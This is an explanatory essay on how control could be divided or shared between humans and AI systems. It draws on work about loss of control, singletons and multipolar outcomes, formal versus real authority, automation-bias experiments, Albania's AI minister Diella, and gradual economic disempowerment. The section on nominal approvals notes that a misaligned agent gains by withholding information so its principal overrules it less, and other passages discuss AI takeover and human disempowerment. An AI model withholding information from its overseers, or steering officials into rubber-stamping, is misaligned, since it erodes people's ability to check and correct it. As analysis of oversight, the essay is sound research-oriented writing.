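# Divided and shared control between humans and AI systems in futures with many centres of power

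## What does it mean for humans and AI systems each to hold part of the control?

Divided and shared control are two ways in which humans and AI systems could each decide only part of what happens in the world. Under divided control, each party decides alone within its own domain or territory, while under shared control, several parties take part in the same decisions through votes, vetoes or bargaining. A party is any person, group, state, firm, AI system, or set of AI systems acting together that holds some control. People who study the long-run effects of AI discuss these arrangements when they ask who would run a society in which AI systems can do most of the work that humans do now.

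People who discuss that question usually give two answers. One is that humans stay in charge. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants nations to agree on four guardrails, the first being that AI does what people want and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The other answer is takeover, in which AI systems take charge and humans are disempowered, meaning they lose the ability to influence outcomes.

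Saying that either humans or AI systems are in control can be too simple. Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that a group of humans might use AI systems to seize power and disempower everyone else. Humans would then be in control, but almost no individual human would be. Many plausible futures fit neither description. In one such future, voters elect a parliament that passes a country's laws, while AI systems decide what the factories make, who gets a loan and what bread costs. Whether humans or AI systems control that country depends on the matter in question.

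### Control as setting and getting goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) found that even writers on AI risk who discuss "loss of control" at length seldom explain what people would be losing. Those writers mostly mean that nobody could constrain the AI system any longer. Chin and colleagues start instead from people's goals. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable and whose outcome is not already settled, and then to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that the party wants.

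Each condition rules something out. Nobody can plausibly attain faster-than-light travel. An honest gambler can win the lottery but cannot do so reliably. The sun will rise tomorrow whatever anyone does, so humanity does not control the sunrise. Influence over other things is not enough either, since a farmer who cannot cook goes hungry even after a good harvest.

Watson and Brezovec reject the idea of controlling societies, holding that nobody can command a complex social system from outside and that outsiders can only "perturb" it. Chin and colleagues reply that the methods Watson and Brezovec recommend, such as watching how a system behaves and shaping its conditions, come very close to indirect control through constraints and incentives. This reply seems right, and it matters here because much of any human influence over capable AI systems, and of theirs over humans, would probably work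 through incentives rather than orders.

Chin and colleagues separate the entity, which sets goals, from the system it uses to reach them. A thermostat regulates a room's temperature but sets no goals, so it is part of somebody's system and holds no control. They treat AI systems with little autonomy the same way. More autonomous AI agents may count as entities if they show enough goal-directed behaviour, whether or not they are conscious. An AI system could therefore run a whole port without holding any share of control, if it only pursues goals that its owner set and can still change. It gains a share once it sets or resets goals itself. The line is blurry in practice, because goals can be implicit and observers may have to infer them from behaviour.

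The same framework makes partial control precise with a function *f* that takes a goal *g* and a system *s*. It returns yes if the goal is plausible and the system has a high chance of reaching it, and no otherwise. A party controls *g* if it has available some system *s* for which the answer is yes. The same party can control one goal but not another, even when one is a sub-goal of the other. A human government might control "nobody goes hungry" but not "small farms survive", while AI systems that manage the farmland determine which farms survive. So control is always held by someone over the matter that the goals concern, and it need not be command over another party.

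### The four requirements

Chin and colleagues list four things a party needs to be in control, and one of their examples, a delivery company with trucks and drivers, illustrates all four.

The company must be able to set goals and change them. If bad weather closes a road and a load can no longer be delivered by truck that night, the managers have to choose another goal, such as sending the goods by other transport, delivering late or cancelling the order. A company that could not change its plan would lose control even if every driver followed instructions exactly.

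It also needs a working control loop, a repeating cycle of sensing, decision-making and intervention. The company collects information about trucks and parcels, decides what to change, acts, and then checks again. Its interventions are often indirect, through rules and bonuses, because head office doesn't drive the trucks and drivers have goals of their own. A fault at any step can break the loop. For example, good decision-making doesn't help if the location data arrive a day late.

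Control also requires capacity. W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of regulation and feedback), called this requisite variety, meaning that a system must have enough possible responses to match the disturbances it faces. The company can replace one broken-down truck, but an earthquake that stops most of its drivers overwhelms it. Only the capacity a system will actually use counts. A heating system powerful enough for a blizzard still fails in one if its owner has set it never to run at full power.

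The last requirement is that the goals of the parts agree well enough with the goals of the whole. They need to agree only where they affect each other, so a delivery company has no reason to care if a driver wants to learn the guitar in the evenings. But if the driver steals the load, the company has lost control of the delivery, even though the driver is still in control. Incentives help only partly. If the company pays a bonus for each parcel scanned at the right address, a dishonest driver can scan a parcel there and keep it.

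There is a trade-off between capacity and agreement. Drivers need some discretion to respond to much, but with a great deal of it they can do things the company never wanted. Chin and colleagues suggest that enforcing agreement typically reduces the range of responses a system has, and that too much enforcement can make a party lose control of its higher goals. This is perhaps the most awkward part of the account for anyone designing shared control between humans and AI systems, since the limits that hold an AI system to human goals may also make it worse at the job humans wanted it to do.

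### Control by whom, and at what level

Nobody has absolute control, and control is never simply present or absent. Chin and colleagues treat it as relative to who holds it and at what level. A delivery company doesn't decide how its driver takes a corner, but it can control whether the parcels arrive on time. A shepherd with a dog controls the movement of the flock without controlling each sheep. A party's goals form a hierarchy, from day-to-day operational goals through tactical and strategic ones to its ideals, and the party can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. A driver whose truck skids may recover and still reach the destination, but if the truck crashes, the driver loses control at higher levels too.

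Humans could therefore hand over the daily running of a railway and keep control of what the railway is for. They would have to meet the four requirements at that higher level, which means being able to see how the railway is doing, change its purposes, and respond when something goes wrong. It is unclear whether they would still meet them after twenty years of not running railways, and Chin and colleagues cite evidence that skills fade. In one study, continuous use of AI was associated with a fall in the rate at which endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, when working without it.

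The phrase "part of the control" can also mislead, because control is not a fixed quantity that the parties divide. One party's control can grow or shrink without an opposite change in another's. If fabricated, AI-generated evidence floods the courts, for example, judges lose some control over whether they reach sound verdicts, even if no AI system gains any. Several parties can also lose control together. By a 2025 estimate that Chin and colleagues cite, three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, so a fault at one provider could affect many firms at once. Disempowerment can be relative, where others gain more influence than you do, or absolute, where your own ability shrinks. Bales identifies three mechanisms of disempowerment that differ in this respect. Domination means that AI systems exercise power over people, incapacitation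 undermines people's own power to get what they want, and disenfranchisement leaves AI systems with the key role in determining humanity's future, which could happen while most people live quite well.

### One centre of power or several

A separate set of terms describes how many parties hold power at the highest level. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses the word singleton for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Such an outcome is unipolar, meaning that one party can overrule all the others. In a multipolar outcome, several parties shape the future and none can overrule all the rest.

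The singleton is a broader idea than world government. A democratic world republic could be one, and so could a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human). Bostrom says a singleton could exist without any government, if all advanced cultures came to share the same values or adopted a single moral code that enforced itself. But a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies existed within its reach.

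A singleton can contain many different agents pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does, and a machine singleton might do no more than enforce a few background conditions. Humans and AI systems could thus divide control within a unipolar world, each running their own domain, with a party above them able to cancel the division. This differs from a division that holds because neither side can overrule the other, although daily life in the two cases might look much alike.

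Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. His main evidence was the historical trend from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. That is an extrapolation, and he noted that cryptography might work against some kinds of singleton. He argued that a singleton could prevent arms races and other coordination failures that a world of many independent powers may be unable to avoid. But he warned that if it turned bad, a whole civilisation would turn bad with it, with no neighbouring state to intervene, take in emigrants or serve as a better example.

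"Multipolar" describes how many parties hold power, not whether they are humans or AI systems. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, defines a multipolar scenario as one "where no single agent takes over the world". Five human governments, each with obedient AI systems, satisfy that definition. So do five AI systems that answer to no human, in a world where people have no say, and so does a mixture of the two. "Unipolar" also leaves this open, since a single world council might have only human members, only AI members, or both.

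Writers concerned with the place of humans in a world with many centres of power have had to do more than count those centres. Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* describes multipolar scenarios as competition among states or corporations that hold superintelligent systems, with little regard for anyone outside that group. A separate third scenario, the "ecosystem", covers the case where individual humans, firms and many AI agents depend on one another.

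*The Polarity Problem*, a draft essay that compares unipolar and multipolar outcomes, gives a reason to think humans might do better with several powers than with one. With a single superintelligence, human safety depends roughly on how likely that system is to be aligned, meaning that its goals fit human interests. With several, humanity might survive if enough of them were aligned. Even if most were not, humans might keep some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics. The essay also acknowledges that multipolar worlds have their own dangers. The comparison with small states is suggestive, but a small state has something to offer a coalition, such as a vote, a port or a stretch of border. Humans would need an equivalent, and knowing the number of powers is not enough to tell whether they would have one.

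### Who decides, and whose decision counts

In the delivery company, the driver decides how to drive and the company decides which parcels go where, so control is divided. If a drivers' union bargains with management over the pay formula, control of pay is shared. Divided control needs a boundary, which the parties will disagree about, while shared control needs a procedure, which leads to disputes over whose vote or veto counts most. Many real arrangements use both, with the parties jointly settling a boundary and then acting alone on their own sides of it. Much then depends on the power of revision, which is the practical ability to change or end an arrangement. If one party can redraw the boundary by itself, the other keeps its domain only for as long as the first allows. Humans and AI systems can also work together without sharing control. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*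 (2026) uses the name "centaurs" for actors made up of humans and AI systems, and its examples range from one human directing many AI agents to many humans and many AIs collaborating. In the first case, the human shares no control with the agents if they only carry out the human's goals.

Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, which comes from law, contract or custom. Effective control belongs to the party whose choice determines what happens. A party can have one without the other. Albania appointed an AI chatbot, Diella, as a minister, and Chin and colleagues cite it as a case of AI taking over a decision-making function "at least on paper". The title doesn't show how much the chatbot decided. The opposite case is harder to spot. An official who has relied on an AI system's recommendations for so long that they sign every one still has formal authority but may have very little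 effective control. Economists model this as a gap between formal and real authority.

### Four reference cases

Four simplified arrangements cover most of the ground between human control and AI control. A real society could contain several of them at once.

Case A is human government with an AI-run economy. People elect the government, make the laws and levy the taxes, while AI systems manage the firms, banks and supply chains. In the milder version, the economy is AI-run but people still own the assets. In the stronger version, it is AI-owned, meaning that AI systems also own the assets and keep the income.

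Case B is AI-run infrastructure under human charters. AI systems operate the power grid, the water supply or the payment network day by day. A charter from a human public authority permits them to do this within stated limits, and the authority has the right to withdraw it.

In Case C, humans govern some territories and AI systems govern others, which might be a desert, a stretch of seabed or a region of space. Each party decides alone within its own borders and deals with the other over whatever crosses them, such as trade, pollution and threats.

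In Case D, human and AI members sit in the same council, assembly or board and make decisions together by votes, vetoes or bargaining. This is the purest form of shared control, and neither group has a domain of its own where it can still decide after losing a vote.

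## When does a human office still decide, and when does it only sign?

In most of the four reference cases, a human office has final approval over something that AI systems propose or run. For example, a ministry approves a budget that an AI system drafted, or a regulator renews the charter of an AI-run power grid. An official who signs every recommendation may have little effective control left, but an official with an excellent adviser will also sign nearly everything, so it is hard to tell the two apart by how often they sign.

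### A model of the right to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of this problem and calls effective control "real authority". Aghion and Tirole had firms and bureaucracies in mind, with pairs such as a board and its managers or a thesis adviser and a student. The principal holds the right to decide, while the agent investigates the options and makes a proposal. In the versions below, the principal is a human office and the agent is an AI system.

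The office can carry out one of at least three projects, which all look alike at the start, or none. Doing nothing brings both the office and the AI system zero. One project would bring the office its largest gain, *B*, and one would best serve the AI system's goals, whatever they are. For each side, at least one project is so bad that picking blindly would be worse than doing nothing.

Next, both sides investigate. With probability *E*, the office learns what every project is worth, and otherwise it learns nothing. The same holds for the AI system, with probability *e*. A higher probability takes more effort. The AI system then reports to the office, and the office chooses.

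If the office has found its best project, the office carries it out, whatever the AI system proposed. If only the AI system has learned anything, it proposes the project it prefers, and the office can only accept that project or do nothing. If neither side has learned anything, things stay as they were.

Most of the interest lies in the case where only the AI system knows. The office can't tell whether the proposal is the project it would have chosen. On average it expects some fraction of *B* from it, which Aghion and Tirole write as α, a number above 0 and at most 1 that measures how well the two sides' interests fit. In the simplest version only two projects are worth anything, the office's favourite and the AI system's favourite, and α is the chance that they are the same project. Doing nothing brings zero, so the office gains on average by approving, and a rational office rubber-stamps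 the proposal. The AI system then has effective control over that decision, though it has no right to decide anything. Before the cost of effort, the office can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

A human office still decides when it settles a case itself, and it only signs when it approves a proposal it cannot judge.

Suppose an office learns the best option in 10% of cases (*E* = 0.1) and its AI system does so in 90% (*e* = 0.9). The office settles the 10% of cases where it knows the best option. The AI system settles 90% of the rest, or 81% of all cases, and the other 9% stay as they were. The AI system therefore makes 81 of every 91 decisions, or 89%. In another office under the same law, where *E* = *e* = 0.5, the office settles 50% of cases, the AI system settles 25%, and the remaining 25% stay as they were. There, the AI system makes only a third of the decisions.

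In the 10% office, the right to decide affects who settles 9% of cases, those in which both the office and the AI system know the answer (*E* × *e*), and it changes the result only where they disagree. If a new law gave the final word to the AI system and both sides searched as hard as before, the AI system would settle the 90% of cases in which it knows the answer, and the office would settle the 1% in which only the office knows it. In the office where each side has a one-half chance of knowing the answer, the right to decide affects who settles 25% of cases.

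### Good advice and lost control look alike

When interests fit closely, a sensible office would approve almost everything. The office that settles 10% of cases expects (0.1 + 0.81α)*B*, and the office that settles 50% expects (0.5 + 0.25α)*B*. The 10% office does better whenever α is above about 0.71. At α = 0.9 it expects 0.83*B*, compared with 0.73*B* for the 50% office. Chin and colleagues tie control to reaching one's goals reliably, so on their account the office that decides less could be more in control of its larger aims. This holds only while the AI system's goals stay the same, and an office that can't judge the proposals may not notice if those goals change.

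How often an office refuses proposals is a weak guide to whether it decides or only signs. In the simplest version of the model, an office refuses a proposal only when it knows a better one, so it refuses a share *E*(1 − α) of the proposals it gets. A careless office with *E* = 0.1 and an AI system whose favourite matches its own nine times out of ten refuses 1% of proposals. A careful office with *E* = 0.9 and an AI system that matches it 99 times out of 100 refuses 0.9%, almost the same share. But of all the proposals it gets, the careless office approves 9% that it would have rejected had it known more, compared with 0.1% for the careful office.

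All of this depends on the basic model's assumption that the AI system's favourite proposal never harms the office on average, so blind approval always beats doing nothing. Some real offices could not assume this. If a wrong proposal does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, blind approval beats doing nothing only when α is above 0.9. Aghion and Tirole show in a footnote that an ignorant principal can still make some use of its right to decide. If one of the plausible projects would be harmful, the principal can withhold approval until the agent provides checkable evidence that its proposal is not the harmful one. For example, a minister who doesn't understand a dam can refuse to sign until somebody proves that it won't flood the town.

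The office's reason to investigate also shrinks as the AI system improves. In the model, the gain from a little more *E* is proportional to (1 − α*e*)*B*. With α = 0.9, this is 0.55*B* when the AI system knows the answer half the time and 0.19*B* when it knows nine times out of ten. Officials can therefore reasonably check less as their AI system gets better, and effective control can shift to the system without anyone seizing it. Aghion and Tirole list other pressures in the same direction, including too many files, urgent deadlines, and rules under which several superiors must all agree before they intervene. Company directors who get involved only when they receive the annual report usually have to accept it, because they have no time to do anything else.

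Aghion and Tirole also argue that a principal may do better by overruling its agent less often, because an agent who keeps being overruled has less reason to search for good projects. This advantage probably counts for less with AI systems. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that developers could in principle design AI systems that don't shirk, but that nobody can be sure what such systems are really optimising. If AI systems don't shirk, an office that stops checking its system gets little extra effort in return for the control it gives up.

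### What a job title does to checking

In the model, the office chooses the value of *E*. In real offices, calling the AI system an employee may lower it. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on this practice in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. About 23% said their organisation already listed AI agents on its organisation chart or work chart, and 31% said its leaders presented AI as a teammate or employee.

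About a week later, the managers received five documents containing deliberate errors and had 20 minutes to review as many as they could. HR managers received job descriptions, and finance managers received budget papers. The researchers told one group that an AI tool had drafted the documents, a second that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third that it was Alex, a human employee. The documents were the same whichever author was named. The researchers excluded managers who failed an attention check, leaving 813.

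Across the whole sample, the label made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. But among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on the org chart, the AI-employee label lowered accuracy by about 7 points from 44, or 16%. The accuracy score combines how many errors a manager caught with how many of the flagged items really were errors. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary of an article by members of the same team, reports the drop as 18% fewer errors found. The human-employee label produced no comparable fall, so the word "employee" alone doesn't explain the drop.

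The same managers also became more willing to pass the work on. The researchers let everyone request another reviewer, at first for free and then under a scheme that paid them for asking if they had missed most of the errors and penalised them if they had caught most. With the AI-tool label, 98% asked when it was free and about 45% under the payment scheme. Among managers with AI agents on the chart, the AI-employee label raised requests under the scheme by 22 points, from 50%. Their requests also matched their own results more closely than the AI-tool group's did, which makes sense if they had checked less carefully and knew it. Asked to divide 100 points of responsibility for the documents, they gave themselves 9 points fewer than the AI-tool group did and the AI system 8 points more. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles described their attitude as "it's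 already not my job".

The result is only suggestive. The shift in responsibility is marginally significant, and if the 23% share held in the final sample, the subgroup had fewer than 200 managers, spread over three labels. The researchers also did not randomly assign which organisations put AI agents on their charts, and those that do are larger and keener on AI. Wiles and colleagues checked firm size, industry and the managers' own use of AI, and none of them explained the pattern.

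Every manager in the experiment had the same power to correct or reject the drafts, but a few words about the author changed how some of them used that power. Even when they thought of the drafts as the output of a tool, managers caught only about 41% of the errors in the time they had. A human signature on AI-produced work may mean less than people assume, whatever the AI system's title.

### When deferring is a loss

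Private individuals also hand decisions to AI systems, and far more data exists on them than on officials. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product. After a screening step, an AI model rated each conversation for severity, and in a validation set more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rater's.

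In research reported by Anthropic, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Chat transcripts seldom show what somebody's values really are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, for example when a user hands over a series of decisions that involve values. Anthropic gives the severe rates as about 1 conversation in 1,300 for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Mild cases were much more common, between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% in software development.

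Signs that the harm had happened were rarer, appearing in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions, and the researchers found none for value judgements. Some users regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and one theme was "I should have listened to my own intuition". Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never come back to say so. The study also covered only single conversations with one assistant, and a rate for private chats is weak evidence of how often ministries defer to AI systems.

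Perhaps the most relevant finding for human offices is that users typically asked the AI what to do or say, and seldom pushed back on the answer. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share fell below average where there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but stayed above it where there were signs that they had come to believe something false. Officials' satisfaction with an AI system would therefore be poor evidence that their office still decides.

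Sharma and colleagues distinguish deference from disempowerment. Children defer to parents, and adults sometimes choose to accept somebody's authority. Patients depend on doctors both for treatment and for their understanding of their own illness. This dependence could disempower them, but it does no damage if the doctor acts in the patient's interest as the patient sees it. Whether deferring disempowers somebody depends on how it affects their beliefs, judgements and actions. Aghion and Tirole's α supports a similar point, since an office loses nothing by approving proposals it would have chosen anyway.

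Sharma and colleagues give an example that resembles the position of an official who only signs. A person who values a forest and understands the threat to it is short of time, so they ask an AI system to write a public comment on a plan to clear the forest. If the comment misstates their position, they have acted against their values, even though they could have written a better comment themselves.

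Their definition fits public offices less well in one respect, because it concerns outcomes, not capacities. Losing a skill doesn't count if the person's beliefs and actions stay sound. Their example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. That seems right for a driver. But an office that supervises AI systems has a right to refuse so that it can stop them when they are wrong, and it needs the skill at those times. It could go years without a bad outcome while losing the ability to prevent one.

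### A minister with a title

Diella, Albania's AI minister, is the reverse case. It has a formal title but, so far, very little to decide. The government appointed it in September 2025 to fight corruption in public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. It began as a chatbot that the National Agency for Information Society built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026), *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*.

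Diella, the AI minister, has probably not decided any tenders. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that Delina Ibrahimaj, the economy minister, announced an aim to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year. In a speech published in the agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Edi Rama, the prime minister, presented a new model of centralised purchasing and said that the government was ready to start building the electronic system for it. Diella is to assemble a file on each bidder from more than 40 public registers, and Rama wants it to supervise technical specifications, spending ceilings and the evaluation of bids. According to the government's summary of the plan, humans will still make the decisions, which would mean that officials can overrule Diella.

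Diella's most visible work has been presentation. It introduced the purchasing model in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, and Rama has announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, to work alongside it. By Diella's first anniversary, prosecutors were investigating the agency that developed it over an alleged bid-rigging scheme, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, had already called the virtual minister a smokescreen for a plan to divert public money.

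The allegations are against the agency and don't show that the chatbot did anything wrong, but they do show a second way an AI system's title can mislead. As far as anyone can tell, Diella sets no goals, so it has no control in Chin and colleagues' sense. If somebody configured it to favour certain bidders, that person would have effective control while the public focused on the AI minister.

The reverse could also happen. Under Rama's plan, the officials who sign a contract would work from specifications, price ceilings and bid evaluations that Diella had supervised. They would have the right to decide, but Diella, or whoever configures it, would have most of the information. That would make them similar to the example office that settles 10% of its cases.

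### Signs that an approval is only nominal

Refusals are the easiest sign to count. An office that has never refused anything in thousands of contested cases is probably not deciding much, but a low refusal rate alone proves little, since the careless and careful offices above both refuse about 1% of proposals. Two tests would separate them. The first, modelled on Wiles and colleagues, is to slip proposals with known faults into the pile and count how many the office catches. The second is to have an independent team investigate a random sample of the office's approvals and ask the officials whether they would still sign, given the full facts. In a sample of 200 approvals, the careless office would want to take back about 18 and the careful one probably none.

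Whether an office decides or only signs also depends on whether it has information from sources other than the AI system, such as its own inspectors, its own data, or a rival AI system from a different supplier. The AI system's reports may not be enough. Aghion and Tirole show that when an agent's interests are poorly aligned with its principal's, the agent does better by withholding information that would help the principal investigate, because a better-informed principal overrules it more often. An official who sees bidders only through Diella's files could not easily discover that a file was incomplete. Spot checks on a small sample can deter offences that everybody recognises in advance, such as embezzlement, but they don't help an office work out which of several honest plans it would prefer.

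An office could disagree with its AI system quite often and still almost never refuse, because refusing can do harm of its own. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can stop it afterwards, but only at some loss to itself. The principal then overrules the agent only when going along would lose it more, as when a legislature can remove a president only by impeachment. In Wiles and colleagues' experiment, even the milder step of asking for a second reviewer fell from 98% to 45% once it carried a price. A regulator that refuses might face a blackout while it looks for another grid operator, and a government that lives on taxes from AI-run firms might face a budget shortfall. Observers can ask what happened the last time the office refused, how long the delay was, and who bore the losses.

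A refusal can also make a decision worse because the human is more often wrong. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong in which several decision-makers handle a case in turn, each correcting some errors and introducing others. The one with the highest ratio of errors corrected to errors introduced should go last. They write that this is likely to be a human at the moment, but that further progress could reverse the order. Suppose a human reviewer corrects 40% of the errors that reach them and spoils 5% of the correct answers, a ratio of 8, while an AI system corrects 60% and spoils 2%, a ratio of 30. On accuracy alone, the AI system should decide last, and an office that insists on a human making the final decision will get some cases wrong that the AI system would have got right. The office may still have good reasons to insist, such as keeping the power of revision, but officials will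 feel pressure to stop refusing.

An office's power to decide also depends on whether it could do the work itself or get somebody else to do it. *Delegation and Verification under AI*, a theoretical paper from 2026, models workers who choose how much to delegate to an AI system and how much of its output to check. In the model, very small differences in the ability to check can lead to sharply different behaviour, and workers who check badly may rationally delegate too much. An office that loses some skill may therefore switch abruptly from real review to only signing. Chin and colleagues mention endoscopists whose skills faded, which suggests that the loss can start early. An office can test its own ability by doing part of its work without the AI system for a few weeks, at a time it chooses, and comparing the results.

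## Can humans keep governing if AI systems run the economy?

In Case A, people elect the government and AI systems run the economy, so the country depends on AI systems for work it can't do itself. Voters have formal authority over the government, which has formal authority over the economy. Whether they can still use that authority to control what happens depends partly on matters that constitutions seldom mention, such as where the state gets its money and who serves in its army.

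### How much paid work AI systems can do now

No country is near Case A, but AI systems are improving quickly at paid work. One measure is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built with the company Scale AI. It consists of real freelance projects, and an agent's score is the share on which its work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. All the projects can be done at a computer, so the scores have little bearing on work such as nursing or roofing.

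Human freelancers still have work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that clients were asking for new combinations of skills and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. These projects are only part of the market, and OpenAI has an interest in the result because it sells AI systems. Still, the finding fits an early stage of automation, in which people who can direct AI systems become more valuable.

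*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) puts labour's share of US output at around 60% for more than a century. A narrower measure counts only employees' pay and benefits, not what self-employed people earn. On that measure, workers received 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, the International Business Times reported in December, and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The share was falling long before AI agents could do paid work, so AI probably explains only part of the drop.

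### Why states answer to their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if labour's share of income keeps falling towards zero, humans could lose control of the economy, and then of the state, without any AI system trying to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies and states currently serve people fairly well, although nothing guarantees this. Shops stock what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because they work. States serve people partly because people have explicit control over them, mainly through voting, and partly because states need people as taxable workers, officials, soldiers and police. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need matters more than voting, and that people overlook it because it has always existed.

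A government that wants a skilled workforce has to build schools. One that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights to the people who will serve in it. Even a dictator has to avoid orders that the security forces would refuse to carry out. It seems hard to deny that this dependence on people explains some of the spread of democracy, though how much is a question for historians.

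Automation removes a government's need to rely on its people for taxes and staff. Firms that insist on human decisions lose business to firms that don't, and governments feel similar pressure from rival states. AI-run firms come to produce most economic output, so they become the main source of tax. AI systems also take over policing, military work and paperwork. Governments have reason to welcome this, because AI officials that work as intended don't take bribes or build personal followings.

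People would still vote, but an election changes who governs only because clerks count the ballots honestly, judges enforce the result, and soldiers won't keep a defeated president in office. If AI systems do all of those jobs, the result takes effect only if those systems, or the people who direct them, allow it. Politicians may also end up approving AI-written laws they can't judge.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the economy, the state and culture would correct one another. Firms that grow rich on AI can spend more on lobbying for rules that favour AI. If wages collapse, the state can tax AI-run firms and pay everybody an income, but people then depend on the state for their income while the state no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the economic fix leaves people relying on a state that has less reason to listen to them.

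In the milder outcome, relative disempowerment, people live well, perhaps better than now, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the harsher one, AI-run industries outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford some necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

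### A richer state that needs its citizens less

In a country with an output of 100, workers might earn 60 and the owners of capital 40. If the state taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 20%, it collects 18 from wages and 8 from capital, so workers pay 69% of the total of 26.

AI systems then take over most of the work. Output triples to 300 while labour's share falls to 10%, so wages come to 30 and capital income to 270. At the same tax rates, the state collects 9 from wages and 54 from capital. Its revenue rises to 63, of which workers pay 14%.

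These numbers change the state's incentives. Suppose better schools would raise workers' productivity and wages by 10%. In the old economy, this would bring in another 1.8 in tax, or 7% of the budget, while in the new one it would bring in 0.9, or 1.4%. A strike that cost workers half a year's wages would have cost the state 35% of its revenue in wage tax alone in the old economy, and more because machines would have stood idle. In the new economy, it would cost the state 7%, and most of the machines would keep running.

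The state could easily afford to look after everyone. Workers' take-home pay falls from 42 to 21. Replacing the lost 21 would take a third of the new revenue and leave 42, which is well above the entire old budget. So the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe is that the state would have less to lose by neglecting people, rather than that it would run short of money.

The example assumes that the state can go on collecting 20% from capital. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, doubt this. Governments usually tax capital more lightly than labour in order to encourage investment, and multinational companies can move profits to low-tax countries by transferring ownership of their digital assets. Irwin and colleagues borrow a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most a state could raise from wages, as a share of GDP. With λ for labour's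 share of income, it is

λ / (1 + ελ)

where ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is 46% of GDP when labour's share is 60%, but only 9.5% when labour's share is 10%. Whatever ε is, the ceiling can't be higher than labour's share itself, so a state that wants to spend more has to tax something else.

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on the units of text that AI models process, which providers already count to bill their customers. With a 10% tax, a company that bills a dollar for tokens would owe the government ten cents. The tax would apply only to final consumers, and the country where people use the AI would collect it, even if the model runs elsewhere.

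A token tax could help with revenue but would do less for citizens' bargaining power. The state would still rely on people as consumers, which would give it some reason to keep them solvent, but only while people do most of the consuming. Korinek and Lockwood also describe a later stage in which AI systems consume resources as well as produce them. Irwin and colleagues set this stage aside because it arises only in the most extreme forecasts.

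### States that live on oil

Some states already get most of their income from sources that depend little on their citizens' work. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. One cause is that rulers who get their money from natural resources gain little from educating their citizens. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect that states and companies that earn their money from AI will also gain little from educating people.

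They suggest watching where state revenue comes from. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of state revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In the tax example above, capital supplies 86%.

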